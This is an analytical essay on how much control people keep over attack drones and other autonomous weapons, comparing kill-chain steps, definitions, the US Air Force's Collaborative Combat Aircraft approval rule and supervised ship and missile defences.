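# Attack drones and human control: when may a machine choose the target?

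## What people and machines decide in an attack

An attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons or is itself a weapon that explodes on its target. For most of the history of armed drones, a person steered the aircraft and fired its missiles, usually over a radio or satellite link. Software now does much of that work. It can hold a course without satellite navigation, pick out a vehicle in a camera image and steer a weapon through the last seconds of its flight. Increasingly, a person sets the aircraft's goal and the software determines how to achieve it.

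Armed forces, governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much of an attack a machine may control. They disagree mostly about choosing the target, and much less about flying. Some hold that a person must approve every attack. Others think it is enough that a person can stop an attack, or has set limits on it beforehand. Still others think certain decisions must never be left to a machine. Comparing these positions requires knowing which decisions an attack involves and who or what can make each one.

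### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on an unplanned target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call the sequence the kill chain. Some steps include several decisions, so dividing the attack into eight steps is clearer.

1. Find. A sensor detects something that might be a target. Commanders have already said what to look for and where.
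2. Identify. People or software establish whether the thing is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of thing it is, and where possible what it is about to do. They also fix its position.
3. Track. Sensors keep hold of it. If they lose it, the identifying has to start again, and perhaps the finding too.
4. Decide to attack. Staff check the target against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the list of things nobody may strike. They estimate the harm to people nearby, and someone with the authority approves.
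5. Choose the weapon and the moment.
6. Fire.
7. Guide the weapon to the target.
8. Assess. Sensors show whether the attack had the intended effect and whether to strike again.

The fourth step can take the longest because it has so many requirements. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a case from 7 April 2003, when someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. About three-quarters of an hour passed before a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. Although people ran every step of the attack, Hussein was not among the dead, and American troops captured him alive that December.

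The steps also overlap. When an armed drone finds a target with its own camera, finding and identifying happen almost at once, and approval may follow without lengthy coordination. The person who decides is also not always the person who fires. Under the U.S. Air Force scheme, a crew facing an unplanned target may have to wait for clearance from a controller elsewhere, or headquarters may give the crew criteria in advance and let it judge when a target meets them.

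### Choosing how, and choosing what

A machine can take over any of the eight steps while people keep the rest. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) therefore recommends asking which of a system's functions are autonomous, and to what degree, before calling the whole vehicle autonomous. For example, an aircraft may take off, route around a storm and land with nobody at the controls, but be unable to release a weapon until a person approves.

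Which steps the machine performs matters as much as how many. Lundgren and Wood find it much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than for a person to track a target that a machine has found. The work is shared in both cases, but in the second the machine determines who gets hit.

Choosing how to attack is different from choosing the outcome. How to attack includes the route, height, sensor, angle of approach and final steering. The outcome is which person or object the weapon hits, if any, and with what effect. A missile that works out its own course towards an aircraft the pilot has designated makes many calculations, but none of them are about the outcome. Software that compares two lorries and steers into one of them has chosen the outcome, even though it made only one choice.

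The choice of weapon and moment is a choice of means, but it can also decide the outcome. A heavier bomb on the same target may bring down the house next door, and a strike ten minutes later may hit a bus on the road beside it. This is presumably why the Air Force has its staff estimate collateral damage in the same step in which they match weapons to targets. A person who leaves both choices to the machine gives up very little control over the outcome in an empty desert, but a good deal in a town.

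Some writers object to saying that machines choose anything. Lundgren and Wood, for example, argue that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to ethics or law. Even if they are right, there is still a difference between an attack in which a person's judgement about an object determines that the weapon hits it and one in which software processing sensor data does. Here, a machine "chooses" a target when the software determines which object is hit.

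### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role in an attack come from control engineering, where a loop runs from a sensor to a machine's controls and back. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the definitions that Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, published in 2012. With a human in the loop, the weapon can apply force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and applies force by itself while a person watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

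Having a human in the loop can look the same as having one on the loop, since in both cases a person watches the target on a screen. But if that person doesn't respond, an aircraft with a human on the loop attacks, while one with a human in the loop does not. A person may fail to respond without consenting to the attack, because the enemy has jammed the link or because they need ten more seconds to make out the picture. Designers can reduce this risk by making an aircraft with a human on the loop hold its fire whenever it loses contact, but it will still attack if the link works and the supervisor has not yet made sense of the picture.

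### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". To engage a target is to use the weapon against it. No definition is universally accepted, but *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) identifies this one, from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as the most commonly cited. The directive expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous.

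The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, explains how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then trigger the strike. The sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals, and the weapon fires when the readings match a target profile, a general description of the kind of thing to attack. The defining feature is that users do not choose, and probably will not know, which particular person or object will set off the strike, or exactly when and where. A landmine meets this definition, so an autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Navigating autonomously, or locking on to a target that somebody has already defined, does not make a weapon autonomous in this sense.

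Governments have moved towards similar wording. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that on 4 September 2026 a group of governmental experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a report on three years of work. The report characterises lethal autonomous weapons as able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the human operating them. Delegations had disagreed over the word "identify", and several wanted only "select and engage", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Including "identify" could narrow the category, because a weapon given an already identified target might fall outside it.

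The CCW GGE on LAWS also had to settle how much a person must specify before the choice of target counts as human. Under an earlier draft, the group's *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous even if a human operator sets the target's parameters. The United Nations transcript of the session at which the group completed its work contains a more exact reading. If a person names only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to engage, the system is still autonomous.

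Lundgren and Wood object that definitions this wide cover decades-old radar-homing missiles and, read literally, even a combat dog. They propose restricting the term to machines and specifying, for each system, which functions are autonomous and against what targets. Narrow definitions have a worse fault, because a promise not to develop autonomous weapons rules out almost nothing if hardly any machine can meet the definition. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry has since softened the wording. The wide definition is more useful for asking who picks the target, as long as nobody treats the label "autonomous" as a judgment on the weapon.

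### One radar, six arrangements

Suppose an air force wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar, a truck-mounted radar that watches for aircraft and directs missiles at them. Its crew switch it on, search the sky, switch it off and drive away, so the attacker has little time. The case is realistic, since the ICRC lists military radars among the targets autonomous weapons already attack. People and machines could divide the work in at least six ways.

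| | What the person does | Who chose the object | What the person knew when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Flies the aircraft and fires | The person | What the sensors showed up to the moment of firing |
| (b) | Picks this radar and leaves the rest to the aircraft | The person | How the radar and its surroundings looked at the time of picking, which may be well before impact |
| (c) | Approves or rejects a target that the machine proposes | The machine proposed it and the person decided | Whatever the machine displayed, plus anything the person could check independently |
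| (d) | Watches, and can stop an attack that otherwise goes ahead | The machine, subject to a veto | The same as in (c), provided the person looked in time |
| (e) | Sets an area, a time and a type of target | The machine, within those limits | The description of the target and the general state of the area, but not which radar or what stood beside it |
| (f) | Asks only for a result, such as safe passage through a sector | The machine, including what type of object to hit | The purpose, and little about what the attack would destroy |

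Arrangement (a) is direct control, though "the person" may be a crew together with a controller who clears them to attack and a commander who set the rules. The missile may well guide itself over the last stretch, but people chose the radar as its target.

In (b), the person's information starts to go out of date as soon as they choose the target. During a twenty-minute flight, for example, a civilian convoy may park beside the truck. A harder problem arises if the aircraft loses sight of the truck and picks up a similar one a kilometre down the road. A human crew that loses track of a target has to identify it again. If the aircraft does this alone, by matching what it sees against a description, then no person chose the object it hits, and (b) has become (e) without anyone ordering the change. An attack stays within (b) only if the aircraft can keep track of the chosen truck, or breaks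 off the attack when it cannot.

The same aircraft, software and screen could serve for (c) and (d), but in (d) the weapon can attack if the person does nothing, so a missile can hit a truck without anyone having formed a view about that truck. Under the American definition, this makes the weapon in (d) autonomous. The weapon in (c) is not, because it cannot engage until someone approves. Since the machine has done the searching, the person approving can refuse a bad target but will not easily notice a better one that the machine passed over. The display also matters a good deal. Live video of a truck with a rotating antenna gives the person something to judge, whereas with an icon marked "radar" they mostly have to trust the machine.

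In (e), the target profile might be the radio signal of one model of radar. Israel's Harpy is roughly this kind of weapon. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until a target appears and then dives on it. *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons* (Sheehan, 2025) describes it as fully autonomous in attacking radar systems. The person using such a weapon judges a class of objects and a place, and can judge them very well. If the area is empty and nothing else there sends out that signal, knowing which radar truck the weapon will hit adds little. But a radar truck parked in a hospital yard sends out the same signal. This is why *Target profiles* (2020), by the campaign group Article 36, calls for legal obligations on users to understand their systems and to control the time, duration and location of use. Nobody reviews the individual attack in (e). If a supervisor can veto each strike, it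 becomes a version of (d) with tighter limits.

Under (f), a commander might order "safe passage through the sector between two and three in the morning" without mentioning a radar. The machine might jam the radar, find a route behind a ridge and attack nothing, or destroy the truck. It might also hit the generator, the building where the radar crew sleep, or a telephone exchange that serves both the air defences and a town. In the other five arrangements, a person at least decides what kind of thing the weapon may hit, even if only by approving it or not blocking it. Commanders give human subordinates similar orders, and rely on them to know without being told that some ways of carrying out an order are off limits. A commander who adds exclusions for the machine, such as no attacks on people or near buildings, moves (f) partway back towards (e).

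### Why the loop terms mislead

Arrangement (b) can be described as having a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop, depending on the definition. Sheehan defines a human in the loop as one who approves the selection of the target, as a person in (b) does. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, illustrates a human on the loop with a self-aiming rifle that picks the moment to shoot at a target a person has selected, which is also an example of (b). Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO whom DiNapoli cites, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

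People disagree about whether a human is "in the loop" because they count different steps as part of the loop. DiNapoli's *How much human oversight of autonomous weapons is necessary* (2024), an essay in Providence, a magazine on religion and foreign policy, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and releases the missile, which then switches on its own radar and computes its own intercept. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the release, but not if it covers only the steering. DiNapoli raises the same problem with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is developing to fly with crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, then Air Force Secretary, compared the pilot's role to calling plays in football, and it is unclear whether that role puts the pilot in the loop.

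Even if writers agreed on the step, the terms would not show how much the person contributes. The US Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds after a person presses a button to authorise it, but DiNapoli reports that some writers place that person out of the loop because the time to authorise is so short. *Warfare* classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun as out of the loop on similar grounds, although a person can intervene. The ICRC describes close-in defences, which include Phalanx, as human-supervised weapons whose users can cancel an attack. *Humanwashing* (2026) concludes that placing a human in, on or next to the loop reveals little about actual control or oversight.

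James Baker uses "human in the loop" most broadly. He argues in *The Centaur's Dilemma* (2020) that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. By that definition, an official could truthfully promise a human in the loop for any of the six radar strikes, including (f).

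## The view that a person must authorise every attack

Many officers and officials think software may fly the aircraft, search for targets and propose them, but a person must approve each attack before a weapon is released. In the mobile radar example, this rule lets a person fly the aircraft and fire, pick a truck and leave the approach to software, or approve a truck that the machine has found. It forbids an attack that goes ahead unless somebody stops it. The US Air Force has promised to follow this rule with its uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), so the programme offers a working model.

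### Why a person should decide

A main argument for this view is that software cannot judge context. A camera can detect a figure crouching by a road, but whether to shoot depends on what the figure is doing there. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a child who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers infer intent from behaviour, surroundings and social cues, whereas software compares pixels with statistical patterns and returns a probability, which Ramos does not consider judgement. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and others expect more data and computing power to close the gap. Ramos doubts it, because software does well in structured, repetitive conditions. Ground combat is neither structured nor repetitive, partly because the enemy is trying to deceive.

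Better software would weaken that argument more than it would weaken the argument that a person must be able to hold fire. Under an approval rule, the missile stays on the aircraft if the operator is unsure, overloaded or dead. The operator can also spare a target that meets every criterion, for example because the enemy pilot seems to be defecting. Engineers could program exceptions for defectors and other cases they foresee, but a person can recognise a case that nobody foresaw.

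Approval also identifies a person who can be held responsible for the attack. In 2022 Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, a planner at Air Force headquarters, promised that "there will be a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*. When a weapon picks its own target, the commander who launched it, the staff who described the target and the engineers who trained the software may all have contributed to a mistake, and each can blame the others.

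### What a firefight in 2009 proves

Ramos argues for human judgement by describing a case in which it failed. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. The Rangers had already taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, the machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

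This case is weak evidence that people choose targets better than machines. Trained observers identified the target and an experienced leader weighed their reports, but this did not prevent the error. Ramos concedes that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He wants machines to inform the decision but not to make it.

The reports were also less independent than they look. The snipers and machine-gunners were presumably watching the same ground, and if they knew about the intercepts, they expected to see the enemy. Three sources that share a mistaken expectation can all confirm the same error. Approval prevents a wrong attack only if the person giving it can find out that the reports are wrong, and on that ridge Ramos apparently had no way to do so.

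The Khowst episode gives little support to requiring human control as a way to prevent wrong attacks, but a good deal to requiring it so that a person must answer for them. Ramos could answer for the order because he had weighed the reports and given it himself. His commander knew within moments whom to hold responsible, though this did not help the two wounded men.

Heller (2023) argues more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Ramos's platoon, exhausted and under fire, is a fair example of the real alternative to machines. Bo, a legal scholar who replied to Heller, rejects framing the debate as humans against machines and disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy.

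The case for requiring approval does not depend on people choosing targets better than machines do, because the person checks the machine's choices instead of replacing it. Suppose software proposes a hundred targets and five are wrong. Without approval, the weapons attack all five wrong ones. If a person catches three, the weapons attack the other two, and if the person catches none, they attack the same five. Approval cannot add a wrong target to the machine's list. But the person may reject good targets, or take so long that the enemy escapes or shoots first. Commanders may also accept worse software because they expect someone to catch its mistakes, and the software would then propose more wrong targets.

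Ramos limits his argument to close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. This is a problem for anyone who wants a universal approval rule and cites the CCA as the model, because the first job of these jets is air combat, which Ramos more or less exempts. Airliners and friendly aircraft also use the sky, however, and Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, notes that the jets could take on other missions later. Keeping a habit of approving every shot would be easier than restoring it once the targets are on a city street.

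### From flying a drone to giving it tasks

In the first phase of the programme, the Air Force is buying two designs, Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury and General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, both approved for production in June 2026. An Air Force colonel said that month that they had met the goal of costing a third as much as an F-35A fighter, which averages about $83 million, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026). The service wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026). There are too few pilots to steer each of that many aircraft by hand.

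The MQ-9 Reaper, the drone that the United States and Britain used over Afghanistan and Iraq, uses the older form of control, in which a crew at a ground station, often on another continent, flies one aircraft by satellite link and points its camera. Enemark explains in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* that this suits only uncontested skies, because an enemy with modern defences can jam the link or shoot down the aircraft. The signal also takes up to a few seconds to arrive, which matters if a civilian walks into the target area after the missile is launched.

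A fighter pilot flying near a CCA has a shorter link to it, which is faster and harder to jam. But the pilot "manages" the drones, a word Enemark quotes, without continuously steering them or operating their sensors. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force Secretary, envisaged up to five drones per fighter. The pilot might tell them at the outset to fly in a certain direction and look for certain kinds of object. Compared with a Reaper crew, the pilot gains seconds but loses the long, continuous view of the target. A symbol on a display cannot convey everything a crew learns by watching a house for an hour.

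In air combat that loss matters less than it would over a village, because fighter pilots already rely on a radar display to shoot at aircraft too distant to see. Major General R. Scott Jobe, who then set requirements for Air Combat Command, told reporters in 2022 to think of the drone as "an extension of your weapons bay". The comparison works if the pilot has found the enemy aircraft on the fighter's own radar, because the pilot then chooses the target on the same evidence whether the missile is on the fighter or the drone. It fails if the drone's sensors have found the aircraft and its software has labelled the aircraft hostile, because the pilot is then approving the machine's conclusion.

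The generals at that briefing envisaged pilots controlling the drones with a tablet or buttons rather than a stick and throttle. Kunkel imagined a pilot sorting possible targets with the words "live, live, die", which would spare the first two and approve an attack on the third. Take-off, landing, routing, fuel planning and formation flying would be automatic, according to The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*.

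Pilots have since tried working this way. On 21 October 2025 the pilot of an F-22 used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, over a Nevada range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In a demonstration described in General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*, an F-22 sent an MQ-20 commands for tactical manoeuvres, waypoint changes, combat air patrols and airborne threat engagement.

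These commands differ greatly in how much they leave the software to decide. Moving a waypoint does not involve choosing a target. "Die" is an order to destroy one object that the pilot has picked out. An order to patrol an area and engage threats could let the software decide what counts as a threat, unless a person must approve each shot.

### The missile tests

On 15 July 2026 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired a live missile, the first American CCA to do so. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, described the sequence in a statement that Trevithick quotes:

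1. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California.
2. Lattice, Anduril's software, took in a target track. A track is a computer's record of one moving object, which it builds by linking successive sensor readings.
3. An operator tasked the aircraft to engage that target.
4. The aircraft fired an AIM-120, the AMRAAM missile, "as instructed".

The target was simulated. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" and declined to give further details.

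The operator gave the command after the target was tracked and before the shot, as the approval rule requires. But because the target was simulated, the operator did not have to judge whether it was hostile or might be an airliner. The test showed that the aircraft fires when a person tells it to. In earlier stages, the Air Force had used simulations for the same purpose, checking that the platform executed operator commands precisely.

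The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing an AIM-120 over the China Lake range in California, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026). Its target was also "digital", according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). The shot was new because the missile came from inside the aircraft. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) explains that carrying weapons internally keeps the radar signature small, which suits an aircraft meant for the leading edge of combat. A pilot will have the least time to consider a request there, and the enemy will try hardest to jam it.

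In early October, between the two shots, an F-22 pilot sent "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A" in flight, in the Air Force's words, quoted in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). Software on the drone interpreted the directives and carried them out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The July shot tested approval of a live missile launch, and the October flight tested control from a cockpit. A pilot in combat would have to do both at once, with several drones, while flying a fighter.

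Turkey and Australia had fired missiles from similar aircraft at real targets some months earlier. On 29 November 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma, a jet drone made by Baykar, hit a target off Sinop on the Black Sea coast, according to C4ISRNET's *Turkey's Kizilelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup* (2025). The drone's own radar detected and tracked a jet-powered target aircraft before the Kizilelma fired, according to Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing*. Somebody may well have approved the shot, but the Naval News article doesn't mention any approval, so a reader cannot tell whether the attack was approved or autonomous.

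The Australian test is much clearer on this point. On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat drone worked with two crewed aircraft, an F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A radar and command plane. Boeing (2025), which makes the MQ-28, reports that an operator aboard the E-7A took charge of it in flight. The F/A-18F identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then moved into position, received authorisation from the E-7A and destroyed the target drone with an AIM-120 missile.

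Here the fighter supplied the identification and someone in another aircraft approved the attack. Ramos was in much the same position in 2009, authorising fire based on reports from snipers and gunners. The arrangement lets a second person check the identification, provided the E-7A operator can compare the fighter's report with the E-7A's own radar. Otherwise the operator is relying on the fighter crew's report. The arrangement also makes it harder to identify a single decision-maker. The operator approved the shot, but if the F/A-18F had tracked the wrong aircraft, much of the fault would have been its crew's.

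### On the loop for flying, in the loop for firing

SETA's *Next in Aerial Autonomous Weapons* quotes Jason Levin, another Anduril vice president, describing the YFQ-44A as carrying out a mission plan by itself, supervised by an operator "on the loop". The Air Force insists that a person decides on every weapon release, which puts a human in the loop. Both descriptions can be true of the same aircraft because they concern different functions. If the operator does nothing, the aircraft continues to fly its plan but does not fire its missile.

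Calling the whole aircraft "on the loop" hides this difference. Jobe added to the confusion in 2022 by using the phrase for weapons as well. He said that engaging a target would involve "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future", but then described a person who targets a particular track, communicates with the drone and has it engage. That person is in the loop by the usual definition.

The word "autonomous" causes the same trouble. Boeing calls the Australian shot an "autonomous weapon engagement", although one crew identified the target and an operator approved the attack. Enemark thinks American "loyal wingmen", his term for aircraft of this type, appear to belong in the Pentagon's category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. That category fits an aircraft that can attack unless someone intervenes, but the CCA is not such an aircraft if the Air Force keeps its promise.

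### What one authorisation covers

What the U.S. Air Force has promised is less clear. Its press release about the July shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, states flatly that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and adds that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". One paragraph later, it quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's critical weapons programmes, as saying the tests demonstrate that CCA "can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

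The two statements are compatible if the parameters cover only how the attack is carried out. In that case, the pilot decides to attack, picks a track as the target and perhaps sets how close the drone may go. The drone then flies to a firing position, opens its weapons bay and releases the missile at the right moment. The July test fits this reading, since the operator assigned the aircraft one particular target.

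But the parameters could also describe the targets. A pilot might specify any hostile fighter east of a certain line during the next ten minutes. The drone would then decide which aircraft fit that description and fire at each one. An official could still say that the person who set the parameters made the decision to release the weapons. But the drone would be an autonomous weapon under the reading given at the UN experts' session, because the pilot named only a class of targets. White's statement does not exclude this use, and the rest of the press release excludes it only if "decision" means a separate decision about each target.

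How much control the person has therefore depends on what the approval covers, which could be a single missile, a single track or a whole class of targets.

| What the person approves | If the first missile misses | If another enemy aircraft appears |
|---|---|---|
| One missile at one track | The drone must ask again | The drone holds fire |
| One track | The drone may fire again at the same track | The drone holds fire |
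| Every target that fits a description | The drone may fire again | The drone may attack it without asking |

Approving one missile at a time gives the person the most control, and a second chance to notice a mistake. It also delays the next shot when the first missile has missed and the enemy is shooting back. Approving a track seems a reasonable compromise, because the person has still chosen the object. A person who approves everything that fits a description is setting an area, a time and a type of target, and is no longer approving each attack. That arrangement must be justified separately. A vice president of the arms manufacturer Raytheon described its appeal in a 2022 speech that Enemark cites, suggesting that AI might let pilots order armed drones forward to the enemy's positions and leave them to "just fire at will".

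Even when a person approves an attack on a single track, the attack can hit something nobody chose, as with the radar truck that the aircraft lost from sight. If a bomber and a transport plane fly close together and then separate, the track that began with the bomber may continue with the transport plane, and the approval will still look valid.

An approval can also become outdated before the weapon is released. In Boeing's account, the MQ-28 moved into position before it received authorisation, so the operator decided on recent information. In Anduril's account, the operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the time between that order and the missile's release could have been short or long. An approval rule therefore needs limits on when an approval remains valid. The drone might need new approval if it loses track of the target, if something else comes near the target or if more than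 a set number of seconds pass.

In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon, and to define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement process. This advice is useful even to those who insist on final approval, because the people who decide how the software labels a track and what the pilot's display shows determine much of what the pilot can know when approving an attack. That does not mean their judgement can replace the pilot's, since they made it before anyone knew what would be flying beside the target.

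### When approval becomes a formality

Critics doubt that the final approval will be a meaningful check in combat. Enemark describes a drone that rapidly sends its supervising pilot a list of targets, one of which is a civilian aircraft that the software has mislabelled as a threat. In the rush, the pilot approves it with the rest. If five drones each propose one target in the same minute, the pilot has twelve seconds for each while also flying a fighter. Enemark cites an analyst who doubted that fighter pilots in action have time to manage such drones at all. The director of Boeing's programme for these drones has acknowledged that their data could overload the person supervising them.

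Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even against other evidence, makes this worse. Enemark adds that a pilot who cannot follow what is happening may have no choice but to trust the software. This weakens the argument from responsibility as much as the argument from judgement. The Air Force could truthfully report who authorised the shot and when, but it is hard to blame a person who had no chance to find the error, and someone who merely pressed a button has not taken responsibility as Ramos did.

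Supporters can reply that this is a fault in particular arrangements, which designers and commanders can correct. Enemark's own account of meaningful control requires that a person have time to check whether the software has labelled a target correctly, or to examine its estimate of the damage. An air force could therefore limit the number of drones per pilot, or the rate at which they may propose targets. The display could show the sensor evidence next to the label. Better still, someone who is not flying a fighter could give the approval, as the E-7A operator did in Australia. Some militaries have also considered connecting pilots' brains to computers so that they can keep up. Enemark rejects this because, he argues, it would endanger captured pilots and diminish pilots' capacity to act as moral agents.

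Twelve seconds may be too short to establish that a target is legitimate, but under this rule the drone does not fire unless the pilot approves, so even a badly overloaded pilot can prevent an attack by doing nothing. This protection works only if pilots feel free to withhold approval, and they will soon learn to approve requests if their commander treats every unanswered one as a missed chance.

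These corrections all make an attack slower or reduce the number of drones that one person can use, and the Air Force is buying the CCA largely to have more aircraft. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on the target. Waiting a minute to approve an attack on a parked radar may do no harm, but a minute is far too long when an enemy missile is already in the air. An air force that requires a person to authorise every attack has to accept that some enemy aircraft will escape or fire first while that person is deciding.

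## The view that a person able to intervene is enough

A warship under missile attack may be destroyed before a person can approve each shot. Navies have therefore long used weapons that select targets and fire by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. Supporters of this view think that such supervision, known as having a human on the loop, is enough control, at least when waiting for approval would mean being hit. Under this rule, the aircraft in the mobile radar example would attack the truck unless its supervisor objected.

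### When waiting costs lives

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the earth hides them from the ship's radar until they are close. The distance in kilometres at which the radar can first detect one is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers this distance in about ninety seconds, and one three times as fast covers it in about thirty. If eight of the faster missiles arrive together, a person approving shots has less than four seconds for each, and that leaves no time for an interceptor to reach the missiles.

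Under an approval rule, a ship cannot defend itself if its crew are too overwhelmed or injured to respond. Suppose a missed threat does harm H, a wrong shot does harm W, and p is the chance that an object meeting the firing criteria is harmless. If nobody responds, firing does less harm on average than holding fire when pW is smaller than (1 − p)H. If a wrong shot would bring down an airliner carrying as many people as the ship, H and W are equal, and firing does less harm on average when the object is more likely than not a threat. Nobody would want a navy to accept odds that poor, but the comparison explains why a crew might tolerate a higher risk of error from a machine defending the ship than from one hunting lorries.

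A large attack does not always rule out human approval. Forty propeller drones flying at 50 metres a second take over three minutes to cover 10 kilometres. An operator would need almost seven minutes to approve each target separately at ten seconds apiece, but could approve fire on the whole formation with one command if no friendly aircraft were flying among the drones. The argument for a veto is stronger when threats appear suddenly, from several directions, at high speed.

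The Pentagon already treats delay itself as a danger. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of requests to employ counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo aims to speed up permission to buy and field the equipment, not approval of individual shots, but the reasoning is similar.

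### How supervised defences work

The people who run these weapons make most of their decisions before an attack. They choose how automatic the system should be and set the rules for what it may engage. When something approaches, the system classifies it, ranks it against other threats and fires, unless an operator stops it.

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at a range of about a mile, after other defences have failed. Its computer works out from each object's speed and course whether it is heading for the ship, then aims at the most urgent threat. The radar follows the gun's bullets as well as the target, so the computer can correct the aim while firing. The crew can require an operator to order each engagement, or let the gun fire as soon as an object meets its criteria.

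Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls longer-range missiles over a much larger area, so its crew have more to specify. In advance, they enter rules that the Navy calls doctrine statements. One rule might cover any object that approaches above a certain speed and below a certain height without sending a friendly identification signal. A captain can let the ship fire automatically at objects that match this rule while requiring a person to approve every shot at an aircraft.

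On land, the Patriot missile battery protects bases and cities. Its software uses speed, height and path to classify radar tracks as aircraft or kinds of missile, then ranks them by the threat to the places it defends. In semi-automatic mode, operators in a nearby vehicle approve launches. In automatic mode, they watch the ranked threats and can stop an engagement. They rely heavily on the software's labels, which is dangerous when a label is wrong. In 2003, Patriots shot down allied aircraft that the software had misclassified.

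Choosing a defensive system's mode and rules in advance gives people more control over its response to a missile seconds from impact than being able to stop a shot. Before switching to automatic fire, a captain has time to consider which airliners use the area and which friendly aircraft are due back, but an operator watching a fast engagement has very little time to do so.

### What Directive 3000.09 allows

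American policy makes special provision for these defences. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in the version issued on 25 January 2023 as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses three definitions:

- An autonomous weapon system chooses and attacks targets by itself after someone activates it.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can intervene and end engagements, including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
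- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) contrasts lethal autonomous weapons with supervised ones, although the directive counts both as autonomous. Whether an operator can intervene still affects which weapons need special permission.

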